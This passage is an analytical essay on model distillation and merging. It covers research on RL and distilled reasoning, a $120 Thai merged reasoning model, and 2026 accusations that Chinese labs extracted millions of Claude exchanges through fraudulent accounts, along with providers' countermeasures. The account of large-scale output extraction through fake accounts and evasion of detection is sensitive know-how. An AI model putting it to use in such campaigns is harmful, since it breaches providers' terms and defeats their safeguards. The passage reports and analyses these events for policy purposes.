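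*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, April 2025) found this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The models trained by reinforcement learning did better than the original models they were trained from when given one try at each problem, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics test, the original 32B model was about nine points ahead with 128 tries.

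Lucky guesses could produce the same result, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On one set, the base model had solved 25 problems that it usually got wrong, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound. They also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions. In their view, reinforcement learning as then practised mostly made a model better at finding solutions it could already produce.

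Distillation did not follow this pattern. Yue and colleagues compared DeepSeek's 7B student with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model it was trained from, and the student stayed clearly ahead however many attempts both had. They concluded that the student had learned new ways of reasoning from R1. Inspectors could therefore get a fair idea of what ordinary reinforcement learning would bring out by sampling a base model hundreds of times, but the same test would miss part of what a teacher could add. The evidence that it would miss this is thin because it comes from a single student.

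Kim and colleagues accept the result but dispute the explanation. They point out that a teacher's traces contain both a style of reasoning and knowledge of the subject. To separate the two, they trained a small model only on R1-style answers to questions the model could already solve in some of its attempts. Its accuracy rose, but the range of problems it could solve did not grow meaningfully, whereas the range of DeepSeek's own distilled model did. They conclude that new knowledge widens a model's range but reasoning style alone does not. DeepSeek's data were probably also far more plentiful and varied, which could explain some of the difference.

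They also offer a reason why reinforcement learning neglects the hardest problems. The method that DeepSeek used, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation,

where r_i is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The larger A_i is, the more the update favours that answer. If every answer in the group is wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. For a problem that a model solves 1% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 contain no correct answer. Easier problems then determine nearly all the updates, and a small model may get worse at the hard ones as a side effect.

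In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026), Cai, Fang and colleagues replied with a method that targets this weakness. They sample a model 256 times on each problem to find the problems at the edge of its ability. They fine-tune it on teacher-written solutions to 20 of these, then train it with GRPO on a range of problems chosen for its current level, and repeat the cycle three times. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

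This shows that reinforcement learning can build on new skills once a model has them, but not that it finds them unaided, because a teacher supplied solutions to problems the model had failed. Cai and colleagues also cite more optimistic work, including a study in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning widened a model's range. Yue and colleagues used fairly small models and the training runs of early 2025, so their experiments are weak evidence about much larger runs.

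### How few examples are enough

A student model can start reasoning with far fewer samples than the 800,000 DeepSeek used. Training on s1 and LIMO, two widely cited data sets, gave large improvements with small numbers of carefully chosen examples, about 1,000 for s1. In both cases, though, the student was a version of Qwen2.5 that had already been trained beyond the base stage, possibly with reinforcement learning.

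Hu and colleagues avoided that complication by starting from the plain base model, Qwen2.5-32B. They had R1 write one solution to each of the 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, then trained the base model for five epochs on all the solutions, including the 15% that were wrong. They compared the result with three models trained from the same base by reinforcement learning on 8,000 to 57,000 questions.

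| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.8 | 8.3 | 34.9 |
| Best of three reinforcement-learning models on each test | 50.6 | 33.3 | 57.7 |
| Fine-tuned on 920 traces from R1 | 61.2 | 50.0 | 60.0 |

If the traces averaged 10,000 tokens, this training took about 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or six hours on one H100. It closed about four fifths of the gap between the base model and DeepSeek's own 32B student on AIME 2024. The students also picked up R1's style, using "wait" and "perhaps" far more often than the base model and producing answers to AIME problems that were about twelve times as long.

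In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on only 20 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model. The fine-tuned model solved 17.1% of 256 contest problems in a single try, while a specialised mathematics model more than twice its size solved 11.7%. With 50 traces, it solved 19.3%. Training on the 20 traces took roughly 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which an H100 can do in half an hour.

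Twenty solutions can't contain much mathematics, so Du and colleagues infer that the traces switched the model to a different way of working and that it largely had the ability already. This is the main alternative to the view that distillation gives a model new skills. It fits the finding by Kim and colleagues that traces without new knowledge improve accuracy but not the range of problems a model can solve. Another reason to suspect the ability was already there is that recent base models may have seen reasoning traces during pre-training. DeepSeek worried about this and repeated its reinforcement-learning experiment on an older model to rule it out.

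Other results suggest that even a small set can do more than that. With eight tries per problem, Qwen2.5-32B solved 10% of a 2025 contest from Harvard and MIT, and the model trained on 920 traces solved 65%. If the base model could already solve those problems, it did so too rarely for eight tries to show it. Hundreds of tries might narrow the gap, but Hu and colleagues didn't run that test. I don't think the evidence settles whether the training added new ability or drew out what the base model already had, since 920 contest solutions teach some mathematics as well as a style.

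On either view, inspectors can miss an ability if they only prompt the model. The base model scored only 5.4% with the 20 traces in its prompt, but half an hour of fine-tuning would have revealed the ability. The traces have to come from a reasoning model. Du and colleagues asked former competitors in mathematics contests to write out their thinking on 50 problems, and revised the solutions three times, but models trained on them scored between 3.9% and 5.5%. Training on nearly 5,000 solutions from an ordinary chat model gave results little better than those of the mathematics model used for comparison.

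### Weak students, narrow data and the teacher's ceiling

Small students often can't learn from a strong teacher's output. When Du and colleagues repeated their experiment on Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, neither learned to reason this way. Boizard and colleagues trained students of five sizes on 300,000 mathematics questions. At half a billion parameters, the student trained on reasoning traces scored 9.2 on open-ended mathematics, while the one trained on short answers scored 14.5. Small students tended to write long, unproductive traces, and wrong answers were 1.5 to 2 times as long as right ones.

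Training on one subject can also make a model worse at others. In the same experiment, a 3B student trained on mathematical traces gained 12 points over the short-answer student in open-ended mathematics but lost 11 on general tasks. At 14 billion parameters, the loss was under two points. Training on a broader set of 1.3 million questions avoided the problem, and traces then helped on general open-ended tasks at every size. DeepSeek's students were trained on some general data but still improved unevenly. *Quantifying the Capability Boundary of DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports overall gains of only 1.63% for the Qwen students and 2.65% for the Llama students on a broad set of practical tasks, and several got worse at understanding text or extracting information from it.

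The teacher's ability loosely limits the student's. With one attempt per question, all six of DeepSeek's students scored below R1 on all four tests. Mistral's student also scored below its teacher on most tests, but after reinforcement learning it reached 95.9% on MATH-500, against the teacher's 94.3%. Distillation alone mainly spreads abilities that a stronger model already has. An inspector who had tested the teacher thoroughly would therefore know roughly the worst to expect from the student, at least until someone trained the student further.

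### Combining skills from several teachers

Distillation can also combine skills, because the training text can come from more than one model. While building R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned a fresh copy of DeepSeek-V3-Base on the same 800,000 samples, which combined traces from the reasoning model with general data from V3's own fine-tuning. The new model scored 78.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 74.0% for the model that produced the traces. On a test of editing code in several languages, the score rose from 25.6% to 44.8%. A few scores fell, including the one on Chinese exam questions, which dropped from 91.9% to 86.4%.

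Merged models made from mathematics and coding specialists have often lost much of one skill or both. Here a model learned the reasoning skill entirely from text while improving at other things. This is a favourable case because the student was as large as its teacher and had the same base. Some of the gain in code editing also came from new software-engineering data.

The order and proportions of the data affect how many traces are needed and how well the student keeps its other abilities. Boizard and colleagues found that training on short answers first and on traces for the last 25% to 50% of the examples captured most of the gain in accuracy. Mistral mixed 10% of general instruction data into its traces to protect the student's other abilities.

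Developers of open-weight models now use both merging and distillation to combine skills. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists models trained on verified traces alongside systems that fuse several reasoning experts in their weights. To combine two restricted skills through text, someone would need a student with enough capacity to learn both and examples of each teacher doing what it is good at. The mathematics and coding scores above don't show whether such a student could then handle a task that needs both skills at once.

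## A Thai reasoning model made for $120

A developer can use distillation and merging together. In February 2025, a month after DeepSeek released R1, a team at the Bangkok company SCB 10X fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Thai model on traces from R1, then merged it with a 70B model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. *Adapting Language-Specific LLMs to a Reasoning Model in One Day* (Pipatanakul, Taveekitworachai and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost at $120. The merged model solves mathematics problems about as well as DeepSeek's distilled model and keeps to Thai almost as reliably as the original Thai model, a combination neither of those models had.

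### Two parents with opposite weaknesses

The Thai parent was SCB 10X's Typhoon2 70B Instruct, which the company made from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B by training it further on Thai text. DeepSeek made the reasoning parent from Llama 3.3 70B. Both parents belong to the Llama 3.1 family and share a pre-trained base, so the team could merge them.

On the English version of AIME 2024, the Thai model solved 3 of the 30 problems and the reasoning model solved 19. But the reasoning model often failed to answer in Thai. Asked in Thai to convert a point to polar coordinates, it replied entirely in Chinese. The team measured this failure on 500 Thai instructions. An answer passed if it contained only Thai and English characters, with no more English characters than Thai ones. The Thai model's answers passed 98.8% of the time and the reasoning model's 19.0%. The rule checks only the script, so a wrong answer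 in Thai also passes.

### The recipe

1. Take Bespoke-Stratos, a public set of 17,000 problems, mostly in English, with reasoning traces and solutions from R1. Add 6,500 examples from it with the question and solution translated into Thai and the reasoning left in English.
2. Add 500 of R1's answers to general Thai requests. The team collected 1,000 and discarded about half because the solutions weren't in Thai.
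3. Fine-tune the Thai model on these 24,000 examples once, training only a small adapter. The team calls this step alignment, because it is meant to make the two models' internal states more alike before the merge.
4. Merge the result with the reasoning model. The reasoning model gets 75% of the weight up to layer 53 of 80, then a steadily smaller share, down to 12.5% at the last layer.

If *s* is the reasoning model's share at layer *l*, and τ_R and τ_T are the task vectors of the reasoning model and the fine-tuned Thai model, the merged layer is

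θ_l = θ_base + s · τ_R + (1 − s) · τ_T,

where *s* = 0.75 up to layer 53 and *s* = 0.75 − 0.625 · (l − 53)/27 after it. At layer 67, for example, the reasoning model's share is about 43%. The merge also uses DARE to drop 70% of the entries in the Thai task vector in the early layers and 70% of those in the reasoning task vector at the last layer.

The team chose this split because they thought early and middle layers mostly handle comprehension and abstract thinking, while later layers turn the result into fluent text. The idea came from early trials, and they tested it with three merges. M1 gave the reasoning model a 25% share in every layer, M2 gave it 75%, and M3 used the declining share. All three used an earlier fine-tuning set with only 2,000 translated examples.

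| Model | AIME 2024, English | AIME 2024, Thai | MATH-500, English | MATH-500, Thai | LiveCodeBench, English | Thai instructions followed | Answers in Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai parent | 10.0 | 3.3 | 66.2 | 60.9 | 39.9 | 81.4 | 98.8 |
| Reasoning parent | 63.3 | 40.0 | 88.4 | 78.7 | 64.7 | 74.3 | 19.0 |
| M1 | 26.6 | 26.6 | 82.4 | 78.5 | 43.8 | 58.2 | 86.4 |
| M2 | 46.6 | 50.0 | 89.8 | 83.7 | 58.3 | 76.0 | 59.8 |
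| M3 | 46.6 | 40.0 | 90.0 | 81.9 | 55.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 |
| Final model (M3 with the larger set) | 63.3 | 46.6 | 90.4 | 83.5 | 60.0 | 75.9 | 96.0 |
| Merged without fine-tuning | 46.6 | 20.0 | 88.2 | 67.9 | 61.0 | 58.6 | 90.8 |
| Fine-tuned without merging | 10.0 | 16.6 | 72.8 | 67.9 | 35.8 | 60.9 | 98.6 |

### What the merge gained and lost

The final model scores 5.5 points lower than its Thai parent at following Thai instructions. It also scores lower than its reasoning parent at solving programming problems, by 4.7 points in English and 5.5 in Thai. SCB 10X also advises against using it with tools. These losses are small compared with the gains, and much smaller than those in most merges of mathematics and coding specialists.

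Pipatanakul and colleagues report that the final model's average score is 41.6% higher than the Thai parent's. That average covers twelve scores, including how often a model writes out its reasoning before answering. The Thai parent was never trained to do this and scored zero on it. Without that score, the averages are 58.9 for the Thai parent, 66.3 for the reasoning parent and 74.4 for the final model, and the gain over the Thai parent falls to 26%.

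The AIME scores need the most caution, because each problem is worth 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine smaller models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes wide variation on the following year's exam for the same 70B student that the Thai team used. Every AIME score in the table is a whole number of problems out of 30, which suggests one run per model. DeepSeek averaged 64 runs of the student and got 70.0, compared with 63.3 in the table.

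The jump from 3 problems to 19 is far too large to be luck, but the rise from M3's 14 to the final model's 19 could be mostly luck, especially since the English MATH-500 score hardly moved. The team also chose the recipe by its scores on the same tests it reports, which probably inflates the final model's scores a little. It is reassuring that the same recipe, unchanged, also worked with a different Thai-capable parent, Sealion 70B from AI Singapore. Sealion's score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 on AIME in English and from 58.9 to 83.5 on MATH-500 in Thai, and it answered in Thai as often as before.

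The last two rows of the table show what distillation and merging each contributed. Fine-tuning alone got the Thai model to write reasoning traces 97.7% of the time, but it still solved only 3 English AIME problems, whereas Qwen2.5-32B had improved greatly after training on 920 traces. The Thai team suspects the cause was either the Thai model's own limits or the use of a small adapter. Merging alone carried over nearly all of the English mathematics but much less of the Thai mathematics, and the merged model followed Thai instructions worse than either parent. Combining the two steps fixed both problems. The evidence consists of test scores, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning brought the models' internal states closer. It may simply have taught the Thai model to reason in English about Thai questions.

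On Thai MATH-500, the final model scored 83.5, while the better of its two parents scored 78.7. The improvement is probably real, because the Sealion version and the other merges that combined fine-tuning with a 75% share for the reasoning model scored between 81.9 and 85.7. But the reasoning parent scored 88.4 on the same problems in English. As with Sakana AI's Japanese model, an inspector who tested the parent in English would already have seen more mathematical ability than the merged model showed in the new language. The result is therefore strong evidence that merging can combine the parents' abilities, but only weak evidence that it can exceed them.

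An inspector of the merged model would also have to choose its system prompt carefully. This is the set of standing instructions that comes before a user's question. SCB 10X's model card, *Typhoon2-DeepSeek-R1-70B*, lists three options. The most detailed prompt makes the model easiest to control but weakest at reasoning, and the model reasons best with no system prompt. The paper's tests cover reasoning and language, but not refusals or dangerous knowledge.

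### Whether the split between layers is right

The change from M2 to M3 supports half of the team's idea. M3 used more of the Thai model in the last third of the layers, and the proportion of answers in Thai rose from 59.8% to 87.6%, while performance on mathematics in English stayed the same. M3 also changed how many entries DARE dropped in those layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using more of the Thai model. The other half of the idea is untested, because no merge gave the Thai model a larger share in the first layers than in the middle.

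Earlier work suggests that the first layers matter for language too. Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024), in *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B on English mathematics and on general text in four other languages. Resetting the first five and last two of the mathematics model's 32 layers to their original values did not hurt its mathematics. They then replaced the layers at both ends with those of a model fine-tuned on one of the other languages. In Swahili, the combined models averaged 32.4% on school mathematics, compared with 29.5% for the mathematics models and 24.7% for the Swahili ones. In Japanese, which Llama already handled better, the standard version of the combined model scored 38.5%, below the mathematics models' 42.7%.

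A third recipe, from *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), merges a reasoning model with its base to get shorter answers. It scores each layer by multiplying the squared size of its task vector by an estimate of how sharply the model's error rises when that layer's weights change. The layers with the highest scores get the largest share of the reasoning model. In DeepSeek's 7B student, these are near the beginning and end of the network. On a 1.5B model, this method reached an average accuracy of 46.5% on six mathematics tests, compared with 41.5% when all layers got the same share and 47.3% for the original reasoning model. Its answers were less than half as long as the original reasoning model's.

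Varying the share by layer can clearly help, but the three recipes differ in which layers come from which parent. Yu and colleagues had no second language to preserve, which may explain why the reasoning model could dominate the last layers of their merged model. Someone merging for a different skill would probably have to find the right shares by trial and error.

### What the $120 covers

The $120 covers renting four H100 chips for 15 hours at $2 per chip-hour. *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation* (Feng, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) uses a 2026 price of $3.31 an hour for the newer H200. At that price, the same 60 chip-hours would cost about $199.

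The hours also give an upper bound on the computing. At an H100's peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the run used no more than

60 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

The true figure is probably much lower than this upper bound. If the 24,000 examples were as long as DeepSeek's own samples, one training pass over them would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The upper bound is itself only 4% to 6% of the computing DeepSeek needed to fine-tune the 70B student. Merging the models adds almost no computing.

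The $120 leaves out nearly all the work behind the result, including the Llama base, SCB 10X's Thai training, DeepSeek's fine-tuning of the student, and R1, whose base model alone took about 15,000 times the upper bound above. It covers only one run. The team reports results from four fine-tuning sets and the Sealion repeat. At up to 15 hours each, those five runs would cost as much as $600, not counting any unreported failures, translation, testing or wages.

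For enforcement, though, the $120 figure is more relevant. Both parent models were free to download, so a newcomer with the published recipe would pay only for the last step and perhaps a few failed attempts. The low price depends on someone having already released a strong reasoning model from the right family.

### Merging to add reasoning, and merging to keep it

Adding reasoning by merging often fails. In *ReasonAny*, Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026) merged DeepSeek's 7B student with a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned for safety. The student scored 60.0 on AIME 2024, but merges by six existing methods scored between 0 and 10.0. The model merged with DARE could hardly solve school mathematics problems. One likely reason is that DeepSeek built this student from a mathematics version of Qwen2.5, so the two models' weights differed more than their names suggest. The researchers also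 skipped the preparatory fine-tuning that the Thai team found necessary.

Yang and colleagues blame the usual assumption that the most important weights are those with the largest gradients, where a small change most affects the model's error. When they added only the tenth of the student's changes with the smallest gradients to the base model, it solved 83.2% of school mathematics problems, but adding the tenth with the largest gradients broke it. Their method takes low-gradient changes from the reasoning model and high-gradient ones from the specialist, and drops any weight selected from both. It kept the specialist's low rate of harmful answers and raised the merged model's AIME score to 33.3, just over half the student's.

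Feng and colleagues at ETH Zurich worked on the reverse problem. They started with a model that could already reason and wanted to teach it a new task from questions and answers without reasoning traces. Such training often makes a model stop reasoning. To fix this, they average the fine-tuned model with the original, giving the fine-tuned model the largest share at which the merged model still starts to reason on every sample question. Checking this requires only the first few tokens of each answer, so finding the share takes about five minutes.

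| Model | Rust programming: before | Fine-tuned | Merged | Answers with reasoning: fine-tuned | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker 7B | 56.9 | 57.3 | 60.7 | 0% | 98.6% |
| DeepSeek's Qwen 7B student | 30.6 | 50.1 | 41.6 | 63.5% | 100% |
| Olmo3 7B | 46.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Apriel 15B | 62.8 | 63.6 | 66.5 | 33.1% | 100% |

For OpenThinker and Apriel, the merged model beat both of its source models by about three points. For DeepSeek's student, it lost nearly half of the gain from fine-tuning. Olmo3 never stopped reasoning, so the method left the fine-tuned model unchanged. Fine-tuning on Rust had also cut OpenThinker's MATH-500 score from 82.8 to 46.4, and merging raised it to 83.7. *RAIN-Merging* (2026) protects reasoning differently, by removing the part of an instruction-tuned model's task vector that would disturb the reasoning model's internal states while it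 is thinking.

Feng and colleagues report costs of $1.07 to $9.17 per model. Like the $120, these figures exclude the trials used to choose the training settings. The method requires an open-weight reasoning model and several thousand worked answers, which people could write themselves, so it doesn't need a stronger model as a teacher. It may be better at adding knowledge of a field than at improving reasoning, since preliminary experiments on mathematical proofs showed no significant gain.

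## Chinese developers and the outputs of American models

The Thai team used models and reasoning traces that anyone could download. In 2026, American companies and officials accused Chinese developers of distilling closed American models, mostly by sending them millions of requests through fake accounts and training on the answers. This method transfers skills through the models' text output, without access to the weights, which stay on the American companies' servers. American officials and people in the Chinese industry disagree about how much of China's recent progress distillation explains, and nobody has measured it.

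### A small project that its makers described openly

In *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and partner institutions trained a Chinese open-weight model on answers from o1, a closed reasoning model that OpenAI had announced two months earlier.

1. They gave o1 hard mathematics problems and collected its answers.
2. They picked about 5,000 answers in which the model looked back over its work and corrected itself.
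3. GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, translated these into Chinese. This produced 10,750 pairs of questions and answers in the two languages.
4. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on the pairs.

If the pairs averaged 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, one pass through them took about 0.9 to 3.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 6 to 26 hours on a single H100 at 40% of its peak speed.

| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Before | After |
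|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions, first set | 81.6 | 88.0 |
| Open-ended questions, second set | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| General facts in Chinese | 69.1 | 62.7 |
| Safe answers, all 600 questions | 94.3 | 93.0 |
| Safe answers, the hardest-hit 200 of these | 92.0 | 86.5 |

The training data contained only mathematics, yet the model's behaviour changed on unrelated subjects. It did better on open-ended questions, although part of the gain may come from graders' tendency to favour long answers. On one set of 200 safety questions, the number of unsafe answers rose from 16 to 27. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of safety material in the data. Some of the rise could be chance, but the earlier safety score was out of date after about a day of training.

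The same team trained a separate mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-72B, on a larger set of o1's answers. The trained model solved 13 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, while OpenAI's o1-preview solved 12 and o1-mini 21. Its one-problem lead over o1-preview could easily be luck, and the comparison leaves out the model's score before this training, so it doesn't show how much o1's answers contributed.

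Huang and colleagues published the work partly as a warning. They believed that other teams claiming to have reproduced o1 were distilling it without saying so, and that the field would stop developing its own methods if it relied on this shortcut.

### The accusations

The campaigns that American companies describe are thousands of times larger. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The campaigns mainly targeted coding and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

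Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. It says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, account records and, in some cases, observations by other firms. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check its conclusions.

On April 23, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities based mainly in China of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026). In his memorandum, he promised to warn American companies, help them coordinate their defences and look for ways to hold the foreign entities accountable, Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* reports. A day earlier, a House of Representatives committee had approved a bill that would go further. It would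 require the government to assess such campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would allow sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, Anthropic told two senators in June that people linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had generated 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in just over six weeks. Anthropic's next public account, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), came out in September and covered seven Chinese laboratories. It gave counts for five of them, over periods of different lengths, so daily averages are easier to compare than totals.

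| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's July traffic was about 80 times its total in the February disclosure. Some of the growth may reflect better detection. The counts overstate the number of training examples because the companies also used Claude for other work. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean data it had already collected, and Alibaba also had Claude help build its training systems.

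On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory against six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) summarises the charges against each. The agencies wrote, as quoted by CyberScoop, that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. They also alleged that Moonshot used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to help train Kimi K3, which the British and American institutes later tested for hacking skill.

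SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out some limits of the advisory. The agencies infer that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but present no direct evidence that it ordered or coordinated them. They also call DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data, but they don't give their own estimate.

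The dates weaken that last charge. The advisory lists Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and several versions of GPT-4 among the models that DeepSeek targeted. Of these, only versions of GPT-4 were available when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later. The others could have contributed only to later DeepSeek models, so they can't explain the low cost of V3 and R1.

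### The Chinese position and the legal question

American and Chinese officials discussed the matter in Chengdu in July. According to a Reuters investigation in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), US Commerce Department officials warned that some of the data collection could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese officials replied that distillation is a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft, but they made no specific commitments.

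In July, China's commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026). It later called the American claims against Chinese firms "groundless and legally unsound" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026).

The Chinese officials are right about the technique itself, since American companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones and no law bans the practice. But the officials don't address the fake accounts or the terms under which American companies sell access. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid training a competing system without permission. The comparison with American companies is also incomplete, because DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly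 permits distillation.

But breach of contract is a matter for civil courts, and an American company would find it hard to enforce a contract against a developer in China. This may be why American officials have started to speak of theft and national security instead.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents for the same November investigation. These records show distillation spreading from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use. In a 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for small Qwen models. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents, then trained a smaller model to do the planning. The government documents encourage distillation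 as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but contain no instruction to distil American models.

The published papers are the most solid evidence in the dispute, because the researchers themselves describe what they did. They confirm that Chinese developers use American outputs, but they concern fairly small models and older teacher models, and they can't confirm the scale that Anthropic and the agencies allege.

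### How much distillation explains

A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. There is no public estimate of how many months of progress, or what share of it, distillation accounts for.

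The closest thing to a measurement is an estimate of volume by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI. He made it after Anthropic's February disclosure, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. That is 8 to 20 times the fine-tuning set of his institute's Olmo 3 model, and he thought it could noticeably improve a model's later training, but it is only 1% to 3% as much text as DeepSeek used to pre-train V3.

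*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the think tank CNAS (the Center for a New American Security), makes the fullest case that the effect is large. It compares Lambert's estimate with the 6.4 billion tokens in R1's fine-tuning set, a figure from the research group Epoch AI, and says the extracted data would be orders of magnitude larger than R1's set even if split among the three companies. But an equal split would give each company 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times R1's set, and the actual split was far from equal. At the same length per exchange, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to between 1.5 and 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's set. Lambert expected them to make a negligible difference to DeepSeek's next model.

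The later counts are harder to dismiss. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges were equally long, they would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, or between a tenth and a quarter of V3's pre-training data. The amount of useful training text could be much lower, since long tasks repeat material from one exchange to the next. But estimates from February, including Lambert's, may well understate how much Chinese developers were distilling by the summer.

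CNAS also argues that these companies compete fiercely and would hardly spend so much effort and money on distillation if it didn't help. A researcher at Fudan University has urged Chinese companies to stop relying on "shortcuts". China also has fewer firms that sell expert-written training data than the United States does, a gap that American models could fill. All this is good evidence that distillation is worth the effort and money to these companies. It is weaker evidence that they would be far behind without it, because companies in close competition would pay for even a modest advantage.

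Helen Toner, interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, took a more cautious view in April. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026), she said there was strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models and benefit somewhat from it. But she thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason they can follow American developers so closely, let alone the only one. She considered several other factors at least as important, including the inventiveness of Chinese engineers and other forms of theft. Distillation can supply training data and let a developer skip some steps, but it can't copy a whole model.

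Lambert gives a technical reason to agree with her. The strongest models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning. Another model can help set the problems or mark the answers, but the student model has to generate its own attempts, which takes most of the computing. Lambert adds that a good teacher's outputs sometimes make a student worse, so distillation takes research skill. He concludes that it isn't a crucial factor in what Chinese laboratories achieve after pre-training, but he wrote before the much larger counts of September.

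The large gains of DeepSeek's small models don't show how much a stronger model would gain, because those models started far below their teacher. A company that already has a strong reasoning model has less to gain from each answer an American model gives, and might use American models mainly for skills where its own model is still weak.

CNAS describes an experiment that would show how much the distilled data contributes. Someone would train the same Chinese model twice, once with that data and once without it. Nobody outside the companies has the base model, the company's own data and the distilled data together, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The pattern of skills in Chinese models doesn't help much either. They come closest to American models in areas such as programming, which may be easier to distil, but a company short of chips would also choose to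 work on those areas first.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a "main reason". Distilled data is valuable mainly to a company that also has chips, a good base model and skilled engineers, and better data makes all of these more useful. Losing any one of them would slow progress a lot, so the credit can't be divided into shares that add up to 100%. Washington and the people close to the developers could both be right that Chinese models would be much further behind without distillation and without the developers' engineering, respectively.

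Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in 2026, which may soon provide a rough test of whether distillation is the main reason for the narrow gap. If it is, the next Chinese models should fall further behind. The result will be hard to interpret, because developers can still train on data they have already collected, and because the United States announced tighter limits on chip sales to China in November.

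### What providers do about it

Providers try to identify customers and to make answers less useful for training. They verify accounts, look for groups of coordinated accounts, and use classifiers to spot requests that seem designed to produce training data. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious traffic to an organisation so that it can act against all of that organisation's accounts at once. It also shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full trace, which removes much of what makes the outputs of reasoning models so useful for training other models.

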